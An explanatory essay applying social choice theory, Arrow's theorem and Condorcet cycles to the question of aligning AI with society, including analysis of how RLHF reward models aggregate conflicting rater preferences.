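# Can AI be aligned with society if individual preferences do not add up to a full social ordering?

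## The argument and the two kinds of alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the goals people want them to. In 1960, before the problem had this name, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. His warning does not specify which people. An AI system can serve the company that runs it while harming others, and a system meant to serve everyone needs some account of what everyone collectively wants.

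One argument holds that nobody can reliably give such an account. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. According to the argument, people's preferences conflict, and no acceptable method turns them into a complete and consistent ranking for society. On this view, developers should align specialised systems with the people those systems serve, and stop trying to align general-purpose AI with society. Abhilash Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theory's theorems to AI training and recommended narrower systems. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, had already supplied the terms for the two kinds of alignment. They knew the theory's central theorem and still thought that AI could be aligned with society.

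### Delegation in three steps

Korinek and Balwit treat alignment as a form of delegation, in which a person or group that economists call the principal gives an agent a task. They define an agent as anything that can usefully be described as pursuing a goal, whether a person, a company or a piece of software, and concede that this definition is shallow. In the cases economists usually study, the agent is a worker or manager who already has their own goals, and the principal tries to steer them with pay and penalties. With AI, the principal has to supply the agent's goals.

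Delegation pays only if the agent has some discretion. A system that needs exact instructions for every move cannot put its speed or its knowledge to use, but the freedom that makes it useful also lets it do damage when it has the wrong goal. Misalignment can enter at any of three steps:

1. The principal identifies the goal, which includes working out how it weighs against other things she values.
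2. The principal conveys the goal to the agent.
3. The agent carries the goal out, translating it into actions.

Korinek and Balwit illustrate a failure to convey the goal with the example of Tim, who tells his phone assistant late at night to "call Jon". He means his brother Jonathan, but the assistant calls his boss. They illustrate a failure to carry out the goal with the example of Ted, who wants software that screens job applicants without racial bias. Ted deletes race from the training data, but the software uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its decisions are still biased.

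Tim and Ted both know what they want. When the principal is a society, conveying the goal and carrying it out raise the same difficulties as before. The argument from social choice concerns only the task of identifying the goal, which is different for a society because its members want different things.

### Whose goals count

Direct alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals of its operator, whatever the effects on others. The operator is the person or body that creates, runs and controls the system. In practice several firms may share these roles, but Korinek and Balwit treat them as a single operator for simplicity. Social alignment means that an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects.

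Their main example is Mark, who develops a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, and political polarisation rises sharply. Mark learns of this but does not change what he is doing. His system is directly aligned because it does what its operator wants, but socially misaligned because it harms the rest of society.

In a variant of the story, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment because Mark cared about more than engagement and gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and its effects could be identical in the two stories. Only Mark's wishes differ, so nobody can tell from the system's behaviour alone whether it is directly aligned. How society judges the polarisation does not depend on how Mark feels about it.

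Direct and social alignment differ in how they treat externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated for them. A surveillance system intrudes on the people it watches. Systems that replace workers may push down wages across an economy. Externalities can also be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits the public far more than its developer. A system that creates a great deal of value may well be worth having even if it displaces some jobs, so social alignment does not require an operator to eliminate every harmful externality. Korinek and Balwit ask only that the balance of benefits and harms match the one society would choose, which assumes that society has preferences by which to choose.

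Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) draw a similar line in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. They separate "task reliability", where a system does what its developers intend, from "social judiciousness", where its use does not create or worsen undesirable social trends. They too cite recommender systems that maximise clicks as designed but work against social cohesion. They add that the two ideals apply to different objects, since developers can test a model's reliability on a task by itself, whereas its social effects depend on where and how people use it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, goes further and holds that calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom, since a model may suit the firm that profits from it but fail the people it affects.

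### Preferences, orderings and human feedback

Economists commonly describe a goal as a set of preferences, or a ranking of outcomes. The notation A > B means that someone prefers outcome A to outcome B. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed. It is transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A ranking with both properties is a full ordering, and Mishra assumes that each individual has one. A partial ordering is transitive but leaves some pairs uncompared.

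A gap in the social ordering matters when a system has to choose between the unranked options. Suppose that Mark's platform could sort posts by date (A), by predicted engagement (B) or by an editor's judgement (C), and that society ranks A above both B and C but has no settled view on B against C. A system that follows this partial ordering picks A when all three options are available. If A becomes unavailable, the ordering doesn't determine whether the system should pick B or C.

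A preference profile is the list of everyone's individual rankings. An aggregation rule is a method that turns any preference profile into a social ranking or choice. Examples include majority voting and letting a single person decide.

Developers of language models already aggregate preferences, even if unintentionally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score. They then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses without drifting too far from its starting point. Any two scores can be compared, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The scores therefore impose a full ordering on the responses, even where the people who compared them disagreed.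 Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe reward modelling under real disagreement as a form of preference aggregation whose method is hidden. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make the same point about any algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person, and say that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile those people's preferences.

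### Ideal social alignment

What would full success look like? Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark that they call ideal social alignment, and it rests on two assumptions:

- Society has a complete and well-defined set of preferences over all the choices that are relevant for the AI system.
- Society itself creates, operates and fully controls the system.

Under these assumptions, society is the operator, so social alignment reduces to direct alignment. The three steps remain, with their usual difficulties, but the operator and everyone else are no longer in conflict.

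An economist could express society's preferences in this ideal case as a social welfare function, which gives every outcome a score. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, scores an outcome by the utility of the worst-off person. These functions appeal to AI developers because much of machine learning consists of maximising a score. Using one also requires the first assumption, because scoring every outcome means ranking every pair of outcomes.

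The two assumptions can fail separately. A private firm may control a system and ignore a harm that nearly everyone else condemns. Society's preference is then clear, but the firm lacks a reason to follow it. Korinek and Balwit would address this problem with social norms, laws and taxes. But if society's preferences are incomplete, even a public body with full control and the best intentions would sometimes not know what to ask of the system. Replacing the firm with an altruist does not help either. Korinek and Balwit allow that a perfectly altruistic operator could achieve ideal social alignment in theory, but they warn that an altruist who misreads society's preferences, or fails to notice that they have changed, becomes a dictator.

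### The argument in numbered premises

The argument from social choice attacks the assumption that society has complete preferences. In full it runs as follows:

1. To be socially aligned, an AI system needs a social goal to pursue.
2. The social goal must come from the preferences of the individuals who make up society.
3. The social goal must be a full ordering of the options the system may face.
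4. No acceptable aggregation rule delivers a full ordering from every preference profile.
5. Therefore nobody can reliably identify a social goal for a general AI, and developers should align narrower systems directly with the people they serve.

Premise 1 follows from treating alignment as delegation, because without a goal the first of the three steps has no result and the other two have nothing to work on. Premise 2 has democratic appeal, since the obvious alternative is for someone to decide what is good for society without asking its members, but it can be disputed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise treating preferences as an adequate substitute for human values. Anyone who shares their doubts may look for the social goal elsewhere, such as in principles produced by a fair procedure.

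Premise 3 comes from the benchmark of ideal social alignment. It is attractive because a general-purpose system meets an enormous range of situations, and may one day have to choose between any pair of options that society has left unranked. Premise 4 rests on the economist Kenneth Arrow's mathematical proof that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The conclusion includes the word "reliably" because premise 4 includes the word "every". Under premise 4, no acceptable rule works for every possible set of preferences, but a rule may still work well for the preferences people happen to hold on some question.

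The conclusion contains two claims, and the premises support only one of them. If all four premises hold, no method is guaranteed to find a social goal for a general AI. The recommendation to build narrower systems depends on an assumption that is not among the premises, namely that they avoid this difficulty. A specialised system with a thousand users still has a thousand preference rankings to reconcile, and a company or public agency that operates one is made up of people who may disagree.

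### Who holds what

No single author defends all five steps in these words. Mishra argues that "universal" alignment through RLHF is impossible if developers are to treat everyone's feedback equally, and he proposes "narrow" alignment with a limited set of users or a limited domain. He does not use the term social alignment. Much of his case against universal alignment also rests on a separate theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen, on the conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences. He suggests that the future of aligned AI "might be better served" by encouraging smaller developers who align their models with narrow groups of users.

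Aashish Reddy links the two papers in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a 1,000-word essay he wrote for a university course in the philosophy of computing. He writes that Mishra "can be interpreted as suggesting" that social alignment is impossible, because nobody can reliably identify society's goals and convey them to a general AI, and that effort should go into the direct alignment of more specialised systems. Reddy endorses a version of this view, favouring individually tailored AI systems within existing liberal institutions, "while mitigating potential externalities". That qualification brings back part of the social question, because someone has to decide which externalities to mitigate.

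Reddy's translation is also loose, because direct alignment concerns the operator and Mishra's narrow alignment concerns users. In Mishra's example of a classroom conversational agent, the users are the people in the room, while the operator would be the school or the company that sells the software. Narrow and direct alignment coincide only where the operator wants what the users want. They can differ widely, as in the example of Mark's social network.

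Parts of the argument recur in newer work. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) infers from Arrow's theorem that no coherent definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial at once. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, holds that human values do not determine one fixed target for alignment, though developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and affect a wider variety of people. He cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an easy case because its objective is precise and few people have a direct stake in it. Großmann and LaCroix both turn to political and institutional oversight rather than concluding that serving the operator is enough.

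Korinek and Balwit accept premise 4. They agree that no general method combines individual preferences into complete and rational social ones, and they call ideal social alignment unattainable in practice. But they reject premise 3, so they see no need to "give up on social alignment entirely". They define a system as socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings on which society broadly agrees, even though those rankings form only a partial ordering.

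## Why individual rankings do not combine into a full social ordering

Premise 4, which says that no acceptable rule always delivers a full ordering, rests on a mathematical result, and one small electorate is enough to show where the difficulty comes from. Mishra supplies such an electorate. He imagines people who rank three possible outputs of a language model, and he divides them into blocs of 30%, 45% and 25%. With 100 voters, the profile looks like this:

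| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| 45 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 1 |
| 25 | Response 3 | Response 1 | Response 2 |

Every voter has a full ordering, so if the group's ranking turns out incoherent, the fault lies in the combining.

### One profile, several results

The same rankings produce different winners under plurality voting and a run-off. Plurality voting counts only first choices, and response 2 wins with 45. A run-off eliminates the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its supporters to their next choice. Response 3 drops out, its 25 voters move to response 1, and response 1 beats response 2 by 55 to 45.

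Mishra uses the profile to make this point. However, his paper, dated 25 October 2023, appears to swap the two winners: he has plurality choosing response 1 and majority rule "in a ranked choice" choosing response 2. The captions of his tables look swapped too, since the table labelled "plurality" gives full rankings, which plurality ignores, and the table labelled "simple majority" gives only first choices. The slip does no damage to his claim that reasonable rules can disagree. The more serious omission is that he does not mention what happens when the voters compare the responses two at a time:

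- 55 voters prefer response 1 to response 2 (the blocs of 30 and 25).
- 75 voters prefer response 2 to response 3 (the blocs of 30 and 45).
- 70 voters prefer response 3 to response 1 (the blocs of 45 and 25).

This is a majority cycle. Whichever response the group chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. The French mathematician Condorcet discovered this possibility in 1785, and it is now called Condorcet's paradox. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow thought he saw the same pattern in the US Congress, which was considering whether to give no federal aid to schools, aid public schools only, or aid both public and parochial schools.

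Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda favoured a rule that never produces a cycle. Under the Borda rule, a response earns a point each time a voter prefers it to another response. Response 1 earns 55 points against response 2 and 30 against response 3, for a total of 85. Response 2 earns 120 and response 3 earns 95. The totals give a full ordering, 2 > 3 > 1.

But the Borda ordering of responses 1 and 2 depends on whether response 3 is included. When it is, response 2 finishes 35 points ahead of response 1. If the developer withdraws response 3 and counts again, response 1 wins by 55 to 45.

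The Borda rule breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. This condition concerns a slightly different case, in which all the options remain and opinions change. Suppose that the bloc of 45 switches from 2 > 3 > 1 to 2 > 1 > 3. No voter has changed how they rank response 1 against response 2, but the Borda totals are now 130 for response 1, 120 for response 2 and 50 for response 3, so response 1 has overtaken response 2.

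Arrow himself conflated changes in voters' preferences with changes in which candidates are available. To motivate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the poll, and argued that officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and apply the voting rule to the remaining names. Michael Morreau objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) that nobody's preferences change in this story. A candidate has only become unavailable, so the example does not support a condition about what happens when preferences differ.

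The Borda rule's sensitivity to a third option also gives voters a reason to lie. Suppose the bloc of 45 really ranks the responses 2 > 1 > 3. If the bloc votes honestly, response 1 wins, but if it pretends to rank response 1 last, response 2 wins. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he intended his scheme for honest people.

### Arrow's five conditions

Condorcet and Borda studied particular rules and their faults. Arrow worked in the other direction, listing properties that a good rule might have and asking which rules have them. In the form that has since become standard, he imposed five conditions:

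- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible preference profile.
- **Full ordering:** society's ranking is always a full ordering, as each individual's is.
- **Pareto condition:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
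- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no individual whose strict preferences society adopts in every profile, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. With only two options, majority voting satisfies them, because a cycle needs at least three options. Majority voting over three options violates the full-ordering condition, the Borda rule violates independence, and a rule that copies one voter's ranking violates non-dictatorship.

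Unrestricted domain is a demanding condition because the rule has to handle every possible profile of individual rankings. Three options allow 13 different rankings if ties count, so three people can produce 2,197 profiles. Arrow imposed the condition because people may have to choose a rule before they know anyone's preferences. AI developers are in a similar position, since they usually choose a training method before they have collected the feedback.

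Mishra lists four conditions for Arrow's theorem: Pareto, independence, transitivity and the absence of a dictator. The theorem also needs unrestricted domain, which he includes only when discussing Sen's theorem on individual rights, and completeness of the social ranking, which he does not list. Without completeness, a rule could rank one response above another only when every voter does. This rule would satisfy all four of Mishra's conditions, but it would rank nothing in his profile because the voters are not unanimous about any pair.

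Mishra notes that non-dictatorship is a very weak condition. A rule that gave all the power to two raters out of thousands would satisfy it, though few people would call that rule democratic. This makes Arrow's result more striking, because even such a minimal condition is incompatible with the other four.

### The proof in outline

In 1950 Arrow gave a proof for two people and three options. A common proof of the general case starts with a group of voters who can determine the social ranking and shrinks the group until one person remains. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) traces this method to Arrow's later work.

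A group is decisive for response 1 over response 2 if society ranks 1 above 2 whenever everyone in the group does, however the other voters rank them. The Pareto condition makes the group of all voters decisive on every pair. The rest of the proof has three steps.

**A group that is decisive on one pair is decisive on all.** It is enough to assume that the group gets its way on response 1 over response 2 when everyone outside it prefers 2 to 1. Suppose everyone in the group ranks 1 > 2 > 3, and everyone outside it ranks 2 first and the other two however they like. Society ranks 1 above 2 because the group gets its way, and 2 above 3 because everyone agrees, so by transitivity it ranks 1 above 3. By independence, that last ranking does not depend on anyone's opinion of 2. Since it also holds whatever the outsiders think of 1 against 3, the group is decisive on 1 over 3. Similar profiles show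 that it is decisive on the other pairs. In his two-person version, Arrow checked all six ordered pairs this way and showed that someone who prevails against the other person on one pair prevails on every pair.

**Any decisive group of two or more people can be split so that one part is decisive.** This step uses the same three rankings as Mishra's profile. Suppose that the blocs of 30 and 45 together form a decisive group. All 75 of these voters prefer response 2 to response 3, so society ranks 2 above 3. How society ranks responses 1 and 2 leaves two cases:

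- Society ranks 2 above 1. Only the bloc of 45 wants this, and the other 55 voters prefer 1. The bloc of 45 has got its way against everyone else, and by independence it will do so whenever the voters divide like this over 1 and 2. By the first step, it is decisive on every pair.
- Society ranks 1 at least as high as 2. Since 2 ranks above 3, transitivity puts 1 above 3. Only the bloc of 30 wants this, and the other 70 voters prefer 3. By the same reasoning, the bloc of 30 is decisive on every pair.

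**The second step can be repeated until one person is left.** It does not depend on the sizes of the blocs, so it works for any decisive group and any way of dividing it in two. If we start with all 100 voters and divide the decisive group as evenly as possible each time, we reach a single decisive person in at most seven divisions. That person is a dictator, which the fifth condition forbids.

The second step of the proof needs completeness, because its two cases cover every possibility only if society has to compare responses 1 and 2. If society could leave them unranked, neither bloc would gain any power and the shrinking would stop. Korinek and Balwit avoid the theorem at this point because they ask only for a partial ordering. The proof relies on unrestricted domain throughout, since it assigns rankings to voters freely and the rule has to accept them.

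Majority voting shows what the second step requires. It makes any 75 of 100 voters decisive, so when the blocs of 45 and 30 both prefer 2 to 3, society ranks 2 above 3. But it also ranks 1 above 2, against the bloc of 45, and 3 above 1, against the bloc of 30. Because it lets neither bloc decide alone, it produces a cycle in which 1 ranks above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1.

D'Antoni reaches the same conclusion by listing rules and eliminating them. With three voters, three options and no ties, there are 216 possible profiles, and more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways of assigning a social ranking to each of them. Independence and the Pareto condition leave only eight candidate rules:

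- Three are dictatorships, one for each voter.
- One is majority voting.
- One sides with the minority whenever the voters disagree.
- Three reverse one particular voter's preference unless all three voters agree.

If each of the three voters holds a different one of Mishra's three rankings, both majority voting and the minority rule produce a cycle. Each of the reversing rules also fails on some profile. Suppose the voter whose preferences the rule reverses ranks the options 1 > 2 > 3. The other two voters also prefer 1 to 3, but one prefers 2 to 1 and the other prefers 3 to 2. The rule then ranks 3 above 2 and 2 above 1, but unanimity puts 1 above 3, which creates a cycle. This leaves only the dictatorships. With six voters, the same conditions leave more than two billion candidate rules, and all but the six dictatorships fail on some profile. D'Antoni's proof covers rankings without ties,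 and *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends it to rankings that allow them.

### What the theorem does not show

The word "every" in premise 4 matters because a rule can fail on some profile without failing on many. Arrow himself wrote that the voting paradox "need not occur".

The cycle in Mishra's profile disappears if the bloc of 25 swaps its last two choices, ranking the responses 3 > 2 > 1 instead of 3 > 1 > 2. Then 70 voters prefer response 2 to response 1, 75 prefer response 2 to response 3, and 70 prefer response 3 to response 1, so majority voting gives the full ordering 2 > 3 > 1.

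The change works because the voters now place the responses on a common line, with response 2 between responses 1 and 3. Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked. They arise naturally when people judge options by one shared feature, such as the cost of a public project or a candidate's position between left and right. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always yields an ordering. The top option is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are listed in order along the line.

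No such line exists for Mishra's original profile, because the middle option on a line can never be anyone's last choice, and each of his three responses is the last choice of some bloc. Whether actual preferences look more like the original profile or the altered one is an empirical question.

The theorem also has less force for someone who already knows everyone's preferences. Independence only constrains how a rule's results on different profiles relate to each other, so it doesn't restrict how society should rank the options in a single known profile. Soon after Arrow published, the economist Ian Little raised the related objection that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new social ordering, but we need not expect it to be related to the old one in any particular way.

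In Little's view, the theorem allows society to adopt 2 > 3 > 1 for Mishra's original hundred voters. That ordering matches the ranking of the bloc of 45, but this alone does not make anyone in the bloc a tyrant. As Aanund Hylland noted (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), someone whose preferences coincide with society's in one profile may simply have been on the winning side. Little's objection is of limited help to an AI developer, though, because her system will receive many prompts, each with its own profile, and she needs a consistent method for handling them.

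Arrow described his conditions as value judgments that anyone could question, and a rule that breaks one of them may still be worth using. His theorem therefore does not prove that there are no good rules. The Borda rule, for example, satisfies every condition except independence, so the case against it depends on how much independence matters.

Arrow later defended independence by arguing that society can observe people's preferences among available options but not among unavailable ones. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied that independence excludes much more than preferences about unavailable options. Under this condition, the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election could not depend on voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, even though he was also on the ballot and those opinions were just as observable. Response 3 in Mishra's profile is likewise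 an available option that the voters have already ranked.

A better argument for independence comes from strategic voting. Proofs of a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite connect a rule's vulnerability to manipulation with violations of independence, and the political scientist Iain McLean defends the condition for this reason. The argument is serious where voters have a stake in the result and can guess how others will vote, but it is weaker where they have little to gain from misreporting their preferences.

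Arrow proved that no voting rule meets his standard. Mishra's summary of the theorem, that "no unique voting rule" can train AI systems while treating every rater equally, is misleading because it suggests that several rules meet the standard and the difficulty is choosing among them.

Even without a theorem, the plurality count and the run-off show that rules that look acceptable can produce different winners. Mishra draws a sensible practical lesson from this, which holds whether or not Arrow's conditions are the right ones. Two developers could hire raters with identical preferences, combine their judgments by different rules and end up with differently aligned models. An auditor who did not know the rules could not tell why. He therefore proposes that developers disclose their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model and its intended uses. He adds that it would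 be simplest for all developers to agree on one rule, but that it is not obvious how they would do so.

Arrow's proof covers only rules that take rankings as their input, not rules that use information about how strongly people hold their preferences. He left out that information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

### Whether a society has to be rational

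The requirement of a full ordering bears more directly on premise 3 than Arrow's other four conditions do. The economist Buchanan (1954) objected to it early on in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, criticising Arrow for transferring properties of individual choice to collective choice. We expect a person's preferences to be transitive because a single mind makes the choices, and it is unclear why a society's choices should meet the same standard when no single mind makes them.

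Buchanan complained in 1949 that terms such as "social utility" are vague and of little use in discussing policy, as quoted in Essential Scholars' *The "Organismic" versus the Individualistic Conception of Collective Choice* (2023). In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter hosted by Econlib, he and Gordon Tullock argue that anyone who speaks of rationality must first specify which decision-making unit is supposed to be rational.

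Mishra's profile gives the objection some force. If one person preferred 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, we would suspect a mistake, but no voter here has made one. Each voter belongs to exactly two of the three majorities, so nobody holds the cyclic preference. The cycle may even have an advantage, because no bloc has to accept permanent defeat as long as every winner faces a majority that would replace it.

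Arrow argued in 1950 that a community needs an ordering because it has to make choices repeatedly and some options will not always be available. He reasoned that a rational community would therefore rank all the options once and then pick the highest available one each time. He explicitly based this on an analogy with an individual consumer, and Buchanan rejects that analogy.

The second reason, which Arrow added in 1963, does not depend on the analogy. With a transitive ranking, the final choice does not depend on the path by which the group reaches it. Without one, the order of the votes can settle everything. Suppose Mishra's voters compare two responses and then compare the winner with the remaining one:

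| First vote | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2, 55 to 45 | 3 beats 1, 70 to 30 | Response 3 |
| 2 beats 3, 75 to 25 | 1 beats 2, 55 to 45 | Response 1 |
| 3 beats 1, 70 to 30 | 2 beats 3, 75 to 25 | Response 2 |

Any of the three responses can win, and whoever arranges the votes decides which. This is a defect in the procedure, and people can object to it without believing that society has a mind. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* describes "social preference" as partly a term of art, and using it does not commit Arrow to the existence of collective desires.

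Path independence requires slightly less than a full ordering. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1973 that it is enough for the social ranking to be complete and for strict preference to be transitive, even if indifference is not. Sen had already found a rule that meets this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions, but he admitted that people would not find it attractive.

Gibbard then showed that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a group of voters who get their way when they all agree. Each member can also block any strict social preference that goes against their own. If the oligarchy contains only some of the voters, the rest have little say. If it contains everyone, a single dissenter is enough to produce a tie, so the rule gives an AI system almost no guidance. On Mishra's profile, for example, all three responses tie.

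Having an AI system pick only a winning response, instead of ranking them all, does not help much either. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a similar impossibility theorem for rules that select a single winner or a set of acceptable options.

Buchanan is therefore right to reject the idea that a society is irrational if its majorities cycle, but the practical problem remains. A legislature whose majorities cycle can pass one measure this year and replace it later, and its members can argue in public about the order of the votes. An AI system trained to maximise a single score applies the same ordering every time it runs. If its raters' majorities cycle, that ordering must contradict at least one majority, and the developer's choice of training method determines which.

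## What training on human feedback does with disagreement

Developers can train a reward model despite Arrow's theorem, and its scores will always form a full ordering. Since a full ordering is one of Arrow's five conditions and no rule satisfies all five, the training must violate at least one of the other four. Which one depends on decisions that look like engineering details, such as how developers pair responses and whether they merge conflicting labels.

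### From comparisons to a trained model

As Halpern and colleagues explain, developers usually fit the reward model to the raters' comparisons with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the score of response A, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

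Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same as minimising the logistic loss. For each comparison, the loss is log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 if the two are level, and 2.13 if the chosen response trails by two.

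The formula suits raters who share one standard and sometimes misapply it. Suppose that in one case a single rater picks A over B 55% of the time, and in another 55 raters out of 100 always pick A and the other 45 always pick B. The recorded comparisons look the same in both cases, so they produce the same scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

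The developer then uses the scores to train the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. In the idealised case, the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, pairs the responses evenly and can give each response any score at all. The Bradley-Terry scores then rank the responses exactly as the Borda rule does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for human feedback, and Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. The proof is short:

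1. Raise one response's score slightly. The loss falls if the response really wins more often, on average, than the formula predicts, and rises if it wins less often. At the best-fitting scores, therefore, every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.
2. If we count a response's meeting with itself as a tie, the same increasing function converts every response's score into its predicted win rate.
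3. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher actual win rate, and ranking by average win rate is the Borda rule.

Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite when raters are unanimous. It does not change the ranking.

In Mishra's profile, the average win rates are 60% for response 2, 47.5% for response 3 and 42.5% for response 1, which gives the Borda ordering 2 > 3 > 1 as before. The best-fitting scores are roughly 0.27 for response 2, −0.07 for response 3 and −0.20 for response 1. They imply these predictions:

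| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first response | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 55% | 38% |
| 2 over 3 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 over 1 | 70% | 53% |

The scores understate each of the three majorities by the same amount, about 17 percentage points. This turns the narrowest majority into a minority, which breaks the cycle.

Policy training can then magnify the small gaps between the scores. If the original model gives each response a probability of one third, training with β = 1 raises response 2 to 43% and lowers response 1 to 27%. With β = 10, response 2 reaches 96% and response 1 falls to 1%, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer response 1 to response 2.

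Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem on artificial data. Some of the options were either very good or worthless, depending on a coin toss that the reward model could not observe. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

### Two conditions with the same name

Under these ideal conditions, Bradley-Terry training violates independence, the only one of Arrow's conditions that the Borda rule fails. A change in what the raters think of response 3 can therefore reverse the order of responses 1 and 2.

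The machine-learning literature can easily give the opposite impression, because the Bradley-Terry model satisfies a different condition that is also called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this condition in 1959 for a person who chooses from different menus. It requires the odds of choosing A rather than B to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Bradley-Terry scores guarantee this because those odds are exp(r(A) − r(B)), which depends only on the scores of A and B.

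Luce's condition applies once the scores are fixed, whereas Arrow's concerns how a group's ranking responds when people's opinions change. A model trained on Mishra's profile predicts odds of 38 to 62 for response 1 against response 2, whether or not response 3 is available, so it satisfies Luce's condition. But those odds depend partly on the raters' opinions of response 3, and Arrow's condition rules out that dependence.

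### Merging the labels first

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring responses that most people find acceptable over responses with stronger support in a particular contest. Suppose that, in Mishra's example, the bloc of 25 adopts the ranking of the bloc of 30, so that 55 raters rank the responses 1 > 2 > 3 and 45 rank them 2 > 3 > 1. The majorities no longer cycle, and response 1 is the first choice of more than half the raters. Bradley-Terry training still ranks response 2 first, because its average win rate is 72.5%, against 55% for response 1.

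This result is defensible, since 45 raters rank response 1 last and none rank response 2 last. Critics of the Borda rule object that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. When a chatbot answers questions on divisive subjects, the winning response could fairly be called either an acceptable compromise or bland.

Many developers avoid this outcome, perhaps without intending to, by keeping only the majority's verdict when several raters have judged the same pair. They discard the other labels as noise before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each response wins. In the example with two blocs, response 1 wins both its contests and comes first. Merging the labels is thus enough to produce the differently aligned models that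 Mishra warned about.

In the cycle on Mishra's original profile, each response wins one contest and loses one, so the Copeland rule gives all three equal scores. Training on these scores leaves the responses' relative probabilities unchanged, so the starting model in effect determines which response is most likely.

The Copeland rule violates Arrow's independence condition too. If the bloc of 25 switches from 3 > 1 > 2 to 3 > 2 > 1, response 2 wins both its contests and rises above response 3, even though no rater has changed how they rank responses 2 and 3 against each other.

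### Sensitivity to near-duplicates

A response's average win rate depends on the responses it is compared with, so the ranking can change with the mix the developer samples. In Mishra's profile, response 1 overtakes response 2 if response 3 makes up less than a tenth of the sampled responses.

Language models make this problem worse because they often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the sample contains three wordings of response 1, between which the raters are indifferent, and one version each of responses 2 and 3. If the developer pairs the five texts evenly, response 3 wins about 59% of its comparisons and response 2 wins 52.5%. Response 3 now ranks first instead of response 2, although the raters' opinions have not changed and the sample contains no new answer. Response 3 gains because more of the comparisons are now against response 1, and 70% of raters prefer response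 3 to response 1, while only 45% prefer response 2 to response 1. Merging the labels does not help, because response 3 beats each of the three wordings and so also comes first under the Copeland rule.

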